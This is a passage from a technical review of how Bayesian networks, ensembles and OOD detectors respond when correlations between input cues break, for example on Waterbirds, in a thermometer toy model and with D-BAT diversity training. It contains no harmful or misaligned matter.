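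Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, tried to repair the damage by restoring the training correlations. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of corrupted images and transforms the features at each layer so that their means and covariances match those from training. At the highest corruption level, this raised accuracy by 24.6 percentage points for the HMC average and 12.4 for an ensemble of 50 networks. The larger gain for the HMC average is what one would expect if broken correlations harm the Bayesian average more. But matching only the mean and variance of each channel gained 21.9 and 10.6 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on restoring correlations between positions in the image.

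### A prior that limits the untested weights

Izmailov and colleagues propose the EmpCov (empirical covariance) prior as a remedy. It gives each first-layer neuron's weights a normal prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs had variance λ, the weights have prior variance αλ + ε, which is just ε if the inputs never varied in that direction. The posterior still equals the prior there, but the prior now keeps the weight near 0, so the Bayesian average behaves much like the MAP solution.

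For the convolutional network on MNIST, this raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7 to 58.3 percent. It gave no significant improvement on fog or brightness, which shift the average pixel value and harm the network in a different way. It also did not help when the training images contained ten pixels that perfectly indicated the label but were off at test time. Those pixels varied a lot in training, so EmpCov allowed them large weights.

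In the thermometer regression, the uncertainty when the readings disagree depends strongly on the prior. After 100 examples in which the readings agree exactly, with noise variance 1, a standard normal prior gives an epistemic variance of 2 at (1, −1). An EmpCov prior with α = 1 and ε = 0.01 gives 0.02, close to the 0.01 at (1, 1). The EmpCov prior protects the prediction, but in doing so it removes almost all of the increase in variance that would indicate a problem.

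Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the untested direction matters. Wang and Aitchison point out that an older prior, Zellner's g-prior, does the opposite of EmpCov and allows larger weights in low-variance directions. They suspect that EmpCov suits images, where such directions are likely to be uninformative. The difference between two thermometers, however, may be quite informative. If the true weights are (2, 0), the correct prediction at (1, −1) is 2, but the standard prior and EmpCov both lead to a prediction of 0. The error is an unremarkable 1.4 standard deviations with the standard prior, but 14 with EmpCov.

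### Detection with the same posterior

The experiments on corrupted images mainly measure accuracy, which cannot show whether an alarm based on uncertainty would have gone off. Izmailov and colleagues also report calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average was better calibrated than MAP on average, but worse calibrated on the most heavily pixelated images and under the strongest impulse noise. Calibration error does not show whether confidence was too high or too low, and it does not measure how well confidence separates corrupted images from clean ones.

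Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues did measure detection with the 20-layer network, using low confidence as the anomaly score. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes of object, and from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Wang and Aitchison repeated the test with the same HMC samples and their own ensemble:

| AUROC | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues | 0.857 | 0.881 |
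| Ensemble of 50, same study | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| HMC, Wang and Aitchison | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| Ensemble of 50, same study | 0.830 | 0.788 |

So the posterior that did so badly on pixelated images was somewhat better than an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. This fits the idea that the Bayesian average responds to changes that regularised networks do not respond to. The evidence is indirect, though, because these images show new kinds of object rather than familiar objects with a broken relation among their pixels. A purpose-built detector based on Mahalanobis distance did better than HMC on both collections, scoring 0.882 and 0.991.

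Exact inference also does not guarantee good detection. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) studied infinitely wide networks, for which the posterior is a Gaussian process that can be computed exactly. With common architectures, the uncertainty did not reflect where the training data lay. HMC on networks of ordinary size gave consistent results. A random weight on an input that breaks a dependency produces disagreement only if the rest of the network turns it into different answers, which depends on the architecture.

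The conflict between accuracy and detection may be sharpest with little data, when many combinations of inputs happen to be constant in the training set. With 50 MNIST training images, Izmailov and colleagues measured 53.4 percent accuracy for HMC and 66.4 percent for MAP, a gap that had closed by 1,000 images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) compared detection scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with at most 5,000 training images, and the Bayesian scores beat the corresponding scores from single networks. The methods and sample sizes differ, so the two results are compatible with a trade-off but do not establish one.

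### Why an ensemble can miss the break

A deep ensemble consists of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Izmailov and colleagues attribute its robustness to every member being approximately a MAP solution, but this also limits its ability to detect a broken correlation. If the thermometers always agreed exactly in training, every fully regularised member has equal first-layer weights on A and B, and so gives the same output for (2, 0) as for (1, 1). Any disagreement between members is therefore exactly the same at both points.

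Some approximate Bayesian methods have this blind spot too. Mean-field variational inference, a popular one, approximates the posterior with a separate normal distribution for each weight. The thermometer data fix w_A + w_B and leave w_A − w_B free, but the sum and difference of two independent weights are equally uncertain, so the approximation has to be narrow in both directions. Izmailov and colleagues use this to explain why mean-field networks kept more of their accuracy under noise than HMC did, 62.5 percent against 43.2. Dead pixels are an exception because they leave a single weight free, which the approximation can represent.

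The penalty on large weights makes the MAP solution's weights small in untested directions. Without the penalty, the training loss has zero gradient in those directions, so the weights stay where they started. Izmailov and colleagues trained MNIST networks without a penalty from starting weights of different sizes, and smaller starting weights gave better accuracy on most corruptions. Removing the penalty did little harm when the starting weights were small, as they are by default.

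They did not measure disagreement, but an inference follows. If the members of an ensemble start from different, fairly large random weights and nothing shrinks them, w_A − w_B will differ from member to member, and the members can disagree when the thermometers do. In linear regression the match with Bayesian inference can be exact. If the starting weights follow a standard normal distribution, the variance among members at (1, −1) is 2, the same as the posterior variance. The table gives the epistemic variance from each method after 100 examples of exact agreement, with noise variance 1:

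| Method | At (1, 1) | At (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, standard normal prior | 0.01 | 2 |
| Exact posterior, EmpCov prior | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Mean-field approximation | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ensemble with a weight penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble without a penalty, standard normal starting weights | 0 | 2 |

The penalised ensemble has no variance anywhere because penalised linear regression has only one solution, and every member reaches it. Real networks fall between the last two rows. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.0005, each training step shrinks an untested weight by 0.005 percent. After 10,000 steps, 61 percent of the starting value remains, and after 100,000 steps, less than 1 percent. Large leftover weights would presumably also reduce accuracy when the relation breaks, as they do for HMC. A more deliberate approach is to train the members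 to disagree when cues conflict.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles are Bayesian too, because they average exactly over a posterior whose prior is learned from the data. This interpretation does not make the penalised ensemble more responsive at (1, −1), since a prior concentrated on its members' weights rules out values of w_A − w_B that no member has.

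### Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty

Even when ensemble members disagree about a pair of inputs whose correlation has broken, an operator has to distinguish this from ordinary ambiguity. Splitting the entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts is meant to make that possible. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested the split on ImageNet with twelve methods that produce a distribution of predictions, including deep ensembles. For every method, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, so images that scored high on one tended to score high on the other.

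Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is legitimate, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and the models know less about them. The benchmark puts this unavoidable share at 0.45 or less. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites the counterargument that high correlations are consistent with well-calibrated models when the two really do occur together in the data. In its own experiments, the correlation between estimated epistemic uncertainty and aleatoric uncertainty was 0.985 for a pretrained network and 0.312 for one trained from scratch. The ImageNet benchmark used pretrained networks, which may explain part of its result. The problem also occurs outside image classification. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) estimates the two kinds of uncertainty by separate methods, yet their rank correlation still reached 0.91 for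 one model.

The epistemic part was often not the best score for detection. Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well each method could distinguish normal ImageNet photographs from mildly corrupted ones. Among the methods that produce a distribution of predictions, the best was a shallow ensemble, which is a single network with several output layers. When they scored it by its epistemic part instead of its best-performing score, it did no better than an ordinary single network.

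Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, point out that success at OOD detection does not show that an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is correct. To check such estimates, they attach synthetic outputs to 13 real tables of inputs, so that they know the correct posterior. For squared error, they define epistemic uncertainty as the variance of that posterior plus the squared difference between its mean and the model's prediction. Most of the 17 methods they tested tracked the variance better than the total, and so missed errors in the prediction. Under this definition, if the standard normal prior is correct, the penalised thermometer ensemble has an epistemic uncertainty of 2 at (1, −1), but it estimates 0 because its members agree. Their agreement there is therefore no evidence that the prediction is reliable.

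### Ensembles and Bayesian methods on shifted data

Ensembles do respond to many other shifts. For example, members that all discard A − B can still disagree about an unusual value of A + B. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that, in tests on tabular regression, epistemic uncertainty rose more under shift for deep ensembles than for two alternatives that need less computation.

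Researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by giving each ensemble member its own approximate posterior. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that this improves OOD detection but, in large ensembles, lowers performance on familiar data. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead makes the approximate posterior depend on the test input, so that uncertainty can grow for inputs unlike the training data.

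Accuracy and detection can also improve together. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, trained networks to identify sleep stages from recordings of mice, then tested them on five groups of animals that differed in genotype, laboratory or species. For one architecture, replacing a single MAP network with an ensemble of ten raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 76.0 to 82.1 on the new groups. The AUROC for recognising recordings from those groups by their average entropy rose from 0.72 to 0.81. None of the nine methods sampled the posterior as thoroughly as HMC. The groups also differed in several ways at once, so the study cannot isolate the effect of a broken correlation.

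One of the nine, the last-layer Laplace approximation, keeps every layer except the last fixed at its MAP values. It had the same AUROC as the single network, 0.72. One possible explanation is that the earlier layers had already discarded whatever was unusual about the new recordings.

The ensemble was much less useful for finding artefacts, short stretches of recording that human scorers had marked as corrupted. The single network had an AUROC of 0.44, so it tended to be more confident about corrupted stretches than about clean ones. The ensemble had an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as chance.

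## When one cue dominates and confidence stays high

When two cues agree in training, a network often bases its answer mainly on one of them. If the other cue later disagrees, it has little effect on the output, so the network can be wrong and still confident. Researchers often study this with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or land. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes the usual training set, in which 95 percent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 percent of landbirds on land. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so half of its images break the correlation.

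### Why training favours one cue

The two thermometers were equally easy to use, so a penalty on large weights split the weight evenly between them. Cues in photographs differ more in how easy they are to use, and a network can probably tell water from forest more easily than one bird's bill from another's. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) attributes standard training's overuse of the backgrounds in Waterbirds to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to learn the simpler of two predictive features.

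Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that a classifier can learn to rely on a spurious feature even without this bias. They study tasks in which a linear boundary on a reliable feature separates the labels perfectly, while the spurious feature has only two values and is sometimes wrong. A classifier could ignore the spurious feature and make no errors, but two properties of the training data, which they call geometric and statistical skews, lead it to use that feature anyway.

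The geometric skew affects the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a logit of at least 1 in the correct direction. Suppose a classifier must distinguish cows from camels. Shape is positive for cows and negative for camels, and background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Some of these animals are hard cases with a shape value of only ±0.2, while the few animals on the opposite background all have a clear shape value of ±1.

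To classify everything by shape alone, the classifier needs a shape weight of 5, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. But a shape weight of 1.67 and a background weight of 0.67 also give every example a margin of at least 1, and this pair has a length of only 1.8. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background. A hard cow on sand has a logit of 1.67 × 0.2 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier misclassifies it as a camel.

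Real data have a similar structure. Nagarajan and colleagues found that fitting more images of handwritten digits requires larger weights, and they suspect that larger samples contain harder examples. Fitting a small conflicting group by shape therefore takes smaller weights than fitting the whole training set that way. Let ρ be the weight length needed to fit the conflicting group by shape alone, divided by the length needed to fit all the data by shape alone. They prove that the background weight lies between 1 − 2√ρ and 1/ρ − 1. In the example, ρ is 1/5, so the bounds are 0.11 and 4. As conflicting examples become rarer, ρ approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1.

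The statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time. Suppose every shape value is ±1, so there are no hard cases and the max-margin classifier ignores the background. Let p be the share of matching examples. The first training step adds 2p − 1 to the background weight for every unit it adds to the shape weight, which is 0.9 when p is 0.95. Later steps reduce this ratio very slowly. With zero starting weights and an exponential loss, the size of the logit after training time t is ln(1 + 2pt) for matching examples and ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t) for conflicting ones. The shape weight is half the sum of these two logits, and the background weight is half their difference. At p = 0.95, the background weight is 24 percent of the shape weight after a time of 1,000 (1.5 versus 6.1) and still 11 percent after a time of 1,000,000 (1.5 versus 13.0).

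To test this in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated matching images until they outnumbered conflicting ones ten to one. This changed the proportions of the data but not its geometry. The networks became more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

If p is 1, the formula gives shape and background equal weights, so the two cancel when they conflict. On real photographs, the background can outweigh the shape. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tested Group DRO, a training method that minimises the error on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst combination was 82.2 percent with training examples in which bird and background conflicted, and 27.6 percent without them.

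*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) measured the influence of each cue by masking part of the image. It gives accuracy for each combination of bird and background on 1,000 Waterbirds test images:

| Visible part of the image | Two matching combinations | Two conflicting combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.6% and 98.2% | 70.5% and 77.0% |
| Bird only | 88.7% and 89.3% | 78.1% and 84.1% |
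| Background only | 90.6% and 97.3% | 30.3% and 34.5% |

Hiding the background lowers accuracy when it matches the bird and raises accuracy when the two conflict. This classifier uses both cues, but if it used only the background, changing the bird would not change the output, and no score based on that output could detect the conflict. The network's inner layers might still contain information about the bird. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that a network's features can encode an object's shape even when texture determines the answer.

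### Familiar backgrounds without the object

A dominant background also makes it harder to recognise that an image contains no bird. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested this on three tasks in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They model an image as a function of invariant features, which identify the class, and environmental features, which only correlate with it. A spurious out-of-distribution (OOD) input shares only environmental features with the training data, like a boat on water for a bird classifier, while a non-spurious one shares neither kind, like a cat indoors.

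In Waterbirds, the correlation r is the share of waterbirds on water, which equals the share of landbirds on land, so at r = 0.5 the background gives no information about the type of bird. The spurious OOD images are landscapes and water scenes without birds. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the classifier must recognise grey hair, and 82.9 percent of the grey-haired people are men. The spurious OOD images show bald men. In ColorMNIST, the digits 0 and 1 appear on coloured backgrounds, and the spurious OOD images show other digits on the same colours. Each digit has two associated colours, each appearing with probability r, so r = 0.25 means no correlation, and at r = 0.45, 90 percent of the images have one of their digit's associated colours.

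Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, four times for each setting. They scored images with the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which is low when no class has a large logit. They set the threshold to accept 95 percent of normal images, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted at that threshold. On Waterbirds, FPR95 for spurious OOD images was 59.89 percent at r = 0.5, 74.22 at 0.7 and 74.39 at 0.9.

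The increase on Waterbirds is uncertain because the standard deviation across runs was about 12 percentage points and almost all of the rise came between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7. The shortcut also cannot explain the 60 percent error at r = 0.5, where the background does not predict the label. ColorMNIST gives clearer evidence, with FPR95 rising from 5.4 to 13.5 to 30.5 percent as r increased from 0.25 to 0.35 to 0.45. On CelebA, raising r from 0.7 to 0.8 made little difference (70.2 against 71.3 percent).

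The correlation also made unrelated images harder to detect. On Waterbirds, the average FPR95 across two scene datasets and one house-number dataset rose from 19 percent at r = 0.5 to 51 percent at r = 0.9. Accuracy on familiar images barely reflected these problems, falling only from 96.9 to 94.7 percent.

The environment influenced the predicted classes. The Waterbirds classifier labelled 93.9 percent of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7 percent of the empty land scenes as landbirds. The CelebA classifier labelled 86.5 percent of the bald men as grey-haired.

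### Five scores for the same networks

Ming and colleagues compared the energy score with four others that need no retraining. Plain confidence and ODIN use the network's output, as the energy score does. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the image before computing confidence. The Mahalanobis and Gram scores compare the network's internal features with those from training. For spurious OOD images, the table gives FPR95, again as the share of OOD images accepted, followed by AUROC. The correlation r is 0.7 for Waterbirds, about 0.8 for CelebA and 0.45 for ColorMNIST.

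| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 74.7%, 0.79 | 83.7%, 0.68 | 43.0%, 0.78 |
| ODIN | 77.3%, 0.81 | 81.1%, 0.75 | 38.1%, 0.79 |
| Energy | 74.2%, 0.81 | 71.3%, 0.82 | 30.5%, 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4%, 0.83 | 78.8%, 0.83 | 15.0%, 0.89 |
| Gram | 58.3%, 0.87 | 81.2%, 0.69 | 4.3%, 0.97 |

The Gram score performed best on Waterbirds and ColorMNIST but did little better than confidence on CelebA. Internal features had a much larger advantage over confidence on non-spurious OOD images. Using either the Mahalanobis or Gram score, the Waterbirds network accepted less than 1 percent of those images, compared with 48 percent using confidence. The features were therefore much more useful for detecting an unfamiliar scene than for detecting that the bird was missing from a familiar one.

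Training methods that discourage reliance on the environment hardly helped. Of the five that Ming and colleagues tried, Group DRO had the lowest FPR95 for spurious OOD images. Compared with standard training, it reduced FPR95 from 74.2 to 70.8 percent on Waterbirds and from 71.3 to 68.8 percent on CelebA. Both differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

### Why a familiar environment can be enough

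Ming and colleagues also prove that some OOD inputs with no relevant object receive arbitrarily high confidence. They assume two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and two groups of normally distributed features. The invariant features z_inv have mean yμ_inv and variance σ_inv². The environmental features z_e have mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², which can differ between environments.

Some training methods look for a classifier that is optimal in every environment. This is meant to make the classifier ignore the environmental features, but the proof shows how it can fail. If there are no more environments than environmental features, and the environments' means are linearly independent, then there is a unit vector p for which pᵀμ_e/σ_e² equals the same positive value β in every environment. The combination pᵀz_e then looks like a stable cue, and the optimal classifier gives it a weight of 2β in every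 environment.

Now take an OOD input whose object features are perpendicular to μ_inv, so the object provides no evidence for either class. If η is the overall share of class 1, the classifier's probability for class 1 is

p(y = 1) = σ(2β pᵀz_e + log(η/(1 − η)))

where σ( ) is the logistic function. The environment alone determines the answer, and a suitable value of pᵀz_e can give any probability between 0 and 1. With equally common classes and β = 1, a value of 2.3 gives 99 percent confidence. If the environmental variance is also 1, images of class 1 have an average pᵀz_e of 1, and about a tenth of them exceed 2.3. The environment does not have to be extreme to produce high confidence.

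The theorem and the image tests both concern inputs that lack the main cue. An empty lake gives the classifier evidence for "waterbird" but no evidence from a bird, whereas a landbird on a lake gives it evidence for both answers. In the thermometer example with weights (2, 2), the pair (0, 2) has a logit of 4 and the classifier is 98 percent confident, because a reading of 0 on A does not count against B. At (−2, 2) the two readings cancel and confidence falls to 50 percent. A classifier can therefore be confident when one cue is missing but unsure when the cues conflict, so high confidence on empty lakes does not show how it would respond to landbirds on lakes.

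### Confidence when cues conflict

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, examined confidence on inputs with real conflicts between cues. They trained classifiers on five datasets with known spurious correlations and let each classifier abstain when its confidence was below a threshold. They measured accuracy on the remaining predictions for each combination of label and spurious feature. If conflicts reliably lowered confidence, abstaining should have removed many of the errors they caused.

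Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but the worst-performing group often did not benefit. On CelebA, the classifier was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident. On Waterbirds and two other datasets, one of chest X-rays and one of online comments, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the threshold increased. It rose steadily only on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Abstaining on half of all pairs raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the second-worst group. Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network, gave similar results.

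Abstaining when confidence is low can reduce accuracy. Jones and colleagues define the margin as half the log-odds of the predicted class, positive if the prediction is correct and negative if it is wrong. If a group's margins follow a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, the classifier is right on 31 percent of the group. If it answers only when the margin is at least 1 in absolute value, which means at least 88 percent confidence, it is right on just 18 percent of its answers. With a mean of +0.5, the same rule raises accuracy from 69 to 82 percent. Abstaining removes the margins nearest zero, so most of the remaining answers come from the larger tail, which contains the wrong answers when the mean is negative.

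In the X-ray task, the classifier has to recognise fluid around the lungs, which doctors commonly treat with a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube can miss the condition in patients without one, who may be untreated and most in need of a diagnosis.

Jones and colleagues also compared abstaining when confidence is low with a reference rule that keeps the same numbers of correct and incorrect answers but chooses them without regard to group. The worst group's accuracy was substantially lower under the confidence rule. But when models were trained with Group DRO, which made accuracy similar across groups before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy in every group. Confidence was more useful once the shortcut had less influence on the answers, but Group DRO requires someone to label the spurious feature in advance.

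These accuracy curves show whether confident answers are right, not whether low confidence distinguishes conflicting images from matching ones. Some conflicts do lower confidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) examined correct predictions with unusually low confidence and found two photographs of raccoons whose faces were clearly visible. It suggests that confidence was low because the backgrounds differed from those the network associated with raccoons. It picked these photographs for their extreme scores, so they do not show how common such cases are.

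Background conflicts also occur in ordinary photographs. *Noise or Signal* (2020) looked for images that a network classified correctly from the object alone but misclassified from the whole picture, with the same wrong answer it gave for the background alone. Such cases made up about 3 percent of the predictions.

### Shape against texture

Another common test combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) created such images with style transfer, which applies the visual style of one image to the content of another. Networks trained on ImageNet more often named the texture's class, while people more often named the shape's class. Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers.

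This ratio shows which cue wins but not how strongly a network uses either one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8 percent shape answers and 2 percent texture answers has the same shape bias as one with 80 and 20 percent. The usual evaluation also considers only a small set of classes. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all their classes, on average 4 percent of answers named the shape, 21 percent named the texture, and about three quarters named neither.

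Low confidence on these pictures would therefore be hard to interpret, because the network might recognise two conflicting cues or neither cue. People also had trouble, and agreed much less about the textures than about the shapes. Kim and colleagues built a new set of images with clearer cues, and the networks recognised 46 percent of the shapes and 63 percent of the textures in it.

Newer models appear to recognise the original pictures better, at least when they choose from a short list. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested 19 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Only 6 of the 1,200 pictures were misclassified by all 19. These tests record which class a model chooses, so picking the texture with 51 percent confidence counts the same as picking it with 99 percent.

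### Confidence far from the training data

Even when two cues nearly cancel, a large enough disagreement between them can produce high confidence. Suppose the thermometer weights are (2.1, 1.9) instead of (2, 2). At (1, −1), the logit is 0.2 and the classifier is 55 percent confident. At (20, −20), the logit is 4 and the confidence is 98 percent. The confidence stays at 50 percent as the disagreement grows only if the weights are exactly equal.

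*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves a related result for classifiers with ReLU activations. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. If one feature keeps increasing while the others stay fixed, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, where each class's logit changes at a constant rate. If those rates are all different and none is zero, the probability of the class with the fastest-growing logit approaches 1. An earlier proof covered inputs whose features all grow in proportion, as in the thermometer example.

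Ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks also have this problem. As the feature grows, each member's prediction approaches a fixed value, so measures of disagreement between members level off too. These measures can level off at a high value, since members can approach full confidence in different classes. But once they level off, they can't be used to distinguish an extreme input from an even more extreme one.

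The proof does not apply when a rate is zero. This happens if the network ignores the feature in that region, so its confidence does not respond to the feature either. Ulmer and Cinà checked the condition on a synthetic dataset with two features, and about 6 percent of the plotted points violated it. They leave open whether the result extends to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many newer networks use.

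This theory shows that a classifier does not necessarily become less confident as inputs move further from the training data. It applies to values outside the training range, which a simple range check would catch. It does not establish how confident the network will be when each value is ordinary but the correlation between them breaks.

### Detection with separate prototypes

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces SPROD, a detector designed for spurious OOD inputs. SPROD first averages a pretrained network's internal features for each class to get a prototype. Most waterbirds in the training images appear on water, so the waterbird prototype partly represents water, and an image of an empty lake lies close to it.

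SPROD then assigns every training image to its nearest prototype. Waterbirds closer to the landbird prototype are probably the ones on land, so SPROD gives them their own prototype. It then reassigns each image to the nearest prototype of its class and recomputes the averages. The anomaly score of a new image is its distance to the nearest prototype. This procedure needs class labels but not background labels.

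The paper compares SPROD with 11 other detectors on five sets of spurious OOD images. UrbanCars has two spurious cues, the background and a second object. Animals MetaCoCo shows animals in eight kinds of surroundings, with two animals held out as unknown. Spurious ImageNet contains objects such as bird feeders without the birds that usually accompany them. The table gives AUROC for four of the detectors:

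| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| SPROD | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

On CelebA and UrbanCars, confidence had an AUROC below 0.5, so the classifier tended to be more confident about OOD images than about normal ones. Conflicting cues may have lowered its confidence on some normal images, while it stayed confident on images without the main cue. The paper illustrates this pattern with a small artificial dataset.

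Confidence did much better on the two collections with many classes. Another experiment isolated the effect of the score by converting SPROD's distances into class probabilities and using those for detection. Performance fell substantially, especially with only two classes. Class probabilities depend on the relative distances to the prototypes, so in the two-class case an image far from both prototypes can still receive high confidence if it is somewhat closer to one.

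Training the network further on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, particularly for scores based on internal features. This may partly explain why the Mahalanobis score did better here than in Ming and colleagues' experiment, which used a network with this extra training. CelebA remained difficult for every method, although the dataset's labels contain errors, according to the paper.

SPROD's success does not mean it can detect conflicts between familiar cues. Waterbirds on land have their own prototype, so SPROD is likely to treat another one as normal. This is desirable for detecting unknown objects, but not if an operator wants to know that birds have begun to appear on unusual backgrounds.

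### Vision-language models

Waterbirds has one spurious correlation that researchers chose in advance, but nobody has a complete list of the correlations in a large vision-language model's training data. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) look for them in models that rank images by how well they match a text query. Their method captions every image in a collection, extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions, and checks which are more common among the top-ranked images than in the whole collection. For the query "person", smiling people appeared 12 percentage points more often in the top images from one model, AIMv2, than in the full collection.

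The captions can be inaccurate without reversing the result. If they mention a smile for 80 percent of smiling faces and 10 percent of other faces, a true excess of 10 percentage points appears as 7 on average. The direction stays the same as long as the first rate is higher than the second. When Parent and colleagues repeated the test on another collection of faces, 14 of 15 associations had the same direction.

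In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when such associations fail. They started with multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, then used GPT-4o and human reviewers to identify errors caused by a misleading feature. For example, an umbrella can lead a model to answer "rainy" even though sunlight is visible. They generated synthetic images with and without each feature and kept the cases where the feature reduced accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, covers 124 correlations.

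On the original photographs, the best of 15 models answered 37.9 percent of the questions correctly, below the 40.7 percent expected from guessing. The selection of known errors partly explains this, especially for GPT-4o, but models that played no part in the selection had similar trouble. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered 78.8 percent of ordinary questions and 37.4 percent of those about synthetic images with a misleading feature. OpenAI's o3 scored 85.5 and 50.0 percent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not describe current ones. The scores also measure accuracy rather than confidence.

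Prompting corrected some of the errors, which suggests that the models could recognise the neglected cue. Yang and colleagues told models to describe any potentially misleading features before answering and not to rely on them. This raised Llama 3.2 11B's accuracy on the original photographs from 35.5 to 50.0 percent, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not help it.

Further training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on synthetic images with misleading features, then tested it on correlations it had not seen in that training. Accuracy on the original photographs rose from 35.2 to 78.4 percent, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2 to 67.2 percent. When they mixed ordinary questions into the training data, accuracy was 64.8 percent on the photographs and 74.5 percent on ordinary questions. They suggest that the model had been using shortcuts to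 answer many ordinary questions correctly.

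## Training models to disagree when cues conflict

An ordinary ensemble can miss a broken correlation because its members all rely on the same cue. Researchers have therefore trained predictors to fit the same labelled examples but disagree on unlabelled inputs where the cues conflict. If one predictor uses colour and another uses shape, they agree as long as colour and shape go together, so disagreement between them is a sign that the correlation has broken.

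### A colour network and a shape network

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish red squares (class 1) from blue circles (class 0), and the training data contain no other combinations. A network trained in the usual way relies on colour. It gives class 1 a probability of 0.98 for anything red and 0.02 for anything blue. *Agree to Disagree* introduces D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which trains a second network h₂ to minimise

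(1/N) [ Σ L(h₂(x), y) + α Σ A(x̃) ]

The first sum runs over the N labelled examples. L is the usual classification loss, which is small when h₂ gives x its correct label y. The second sum runs over unlabelled images x̃, and α sets how much disagreement counts. A measures agreement with the first network:

A(x̃) = −log [ p₁(1)·p₂(0) + p₁(0)·p₂(1) ]

Here p₁(1) is the first network's probability for class 1, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If each network picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities, the bracket would be the chance that the two answers differ.

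Suppose the unlabelled images are red circles and blue squares. If the second network also relies on colour, the bracket for a red circle is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.039, so A is 3.2. If it relies on shape instead, the bracket is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.961 and A is 0.04. Both options fit the training labels equally well, so minimising the total loss favours shape. *Agree to Disagree* proves this for two binary features that always agree in training and always conflict in the unlabelled data.

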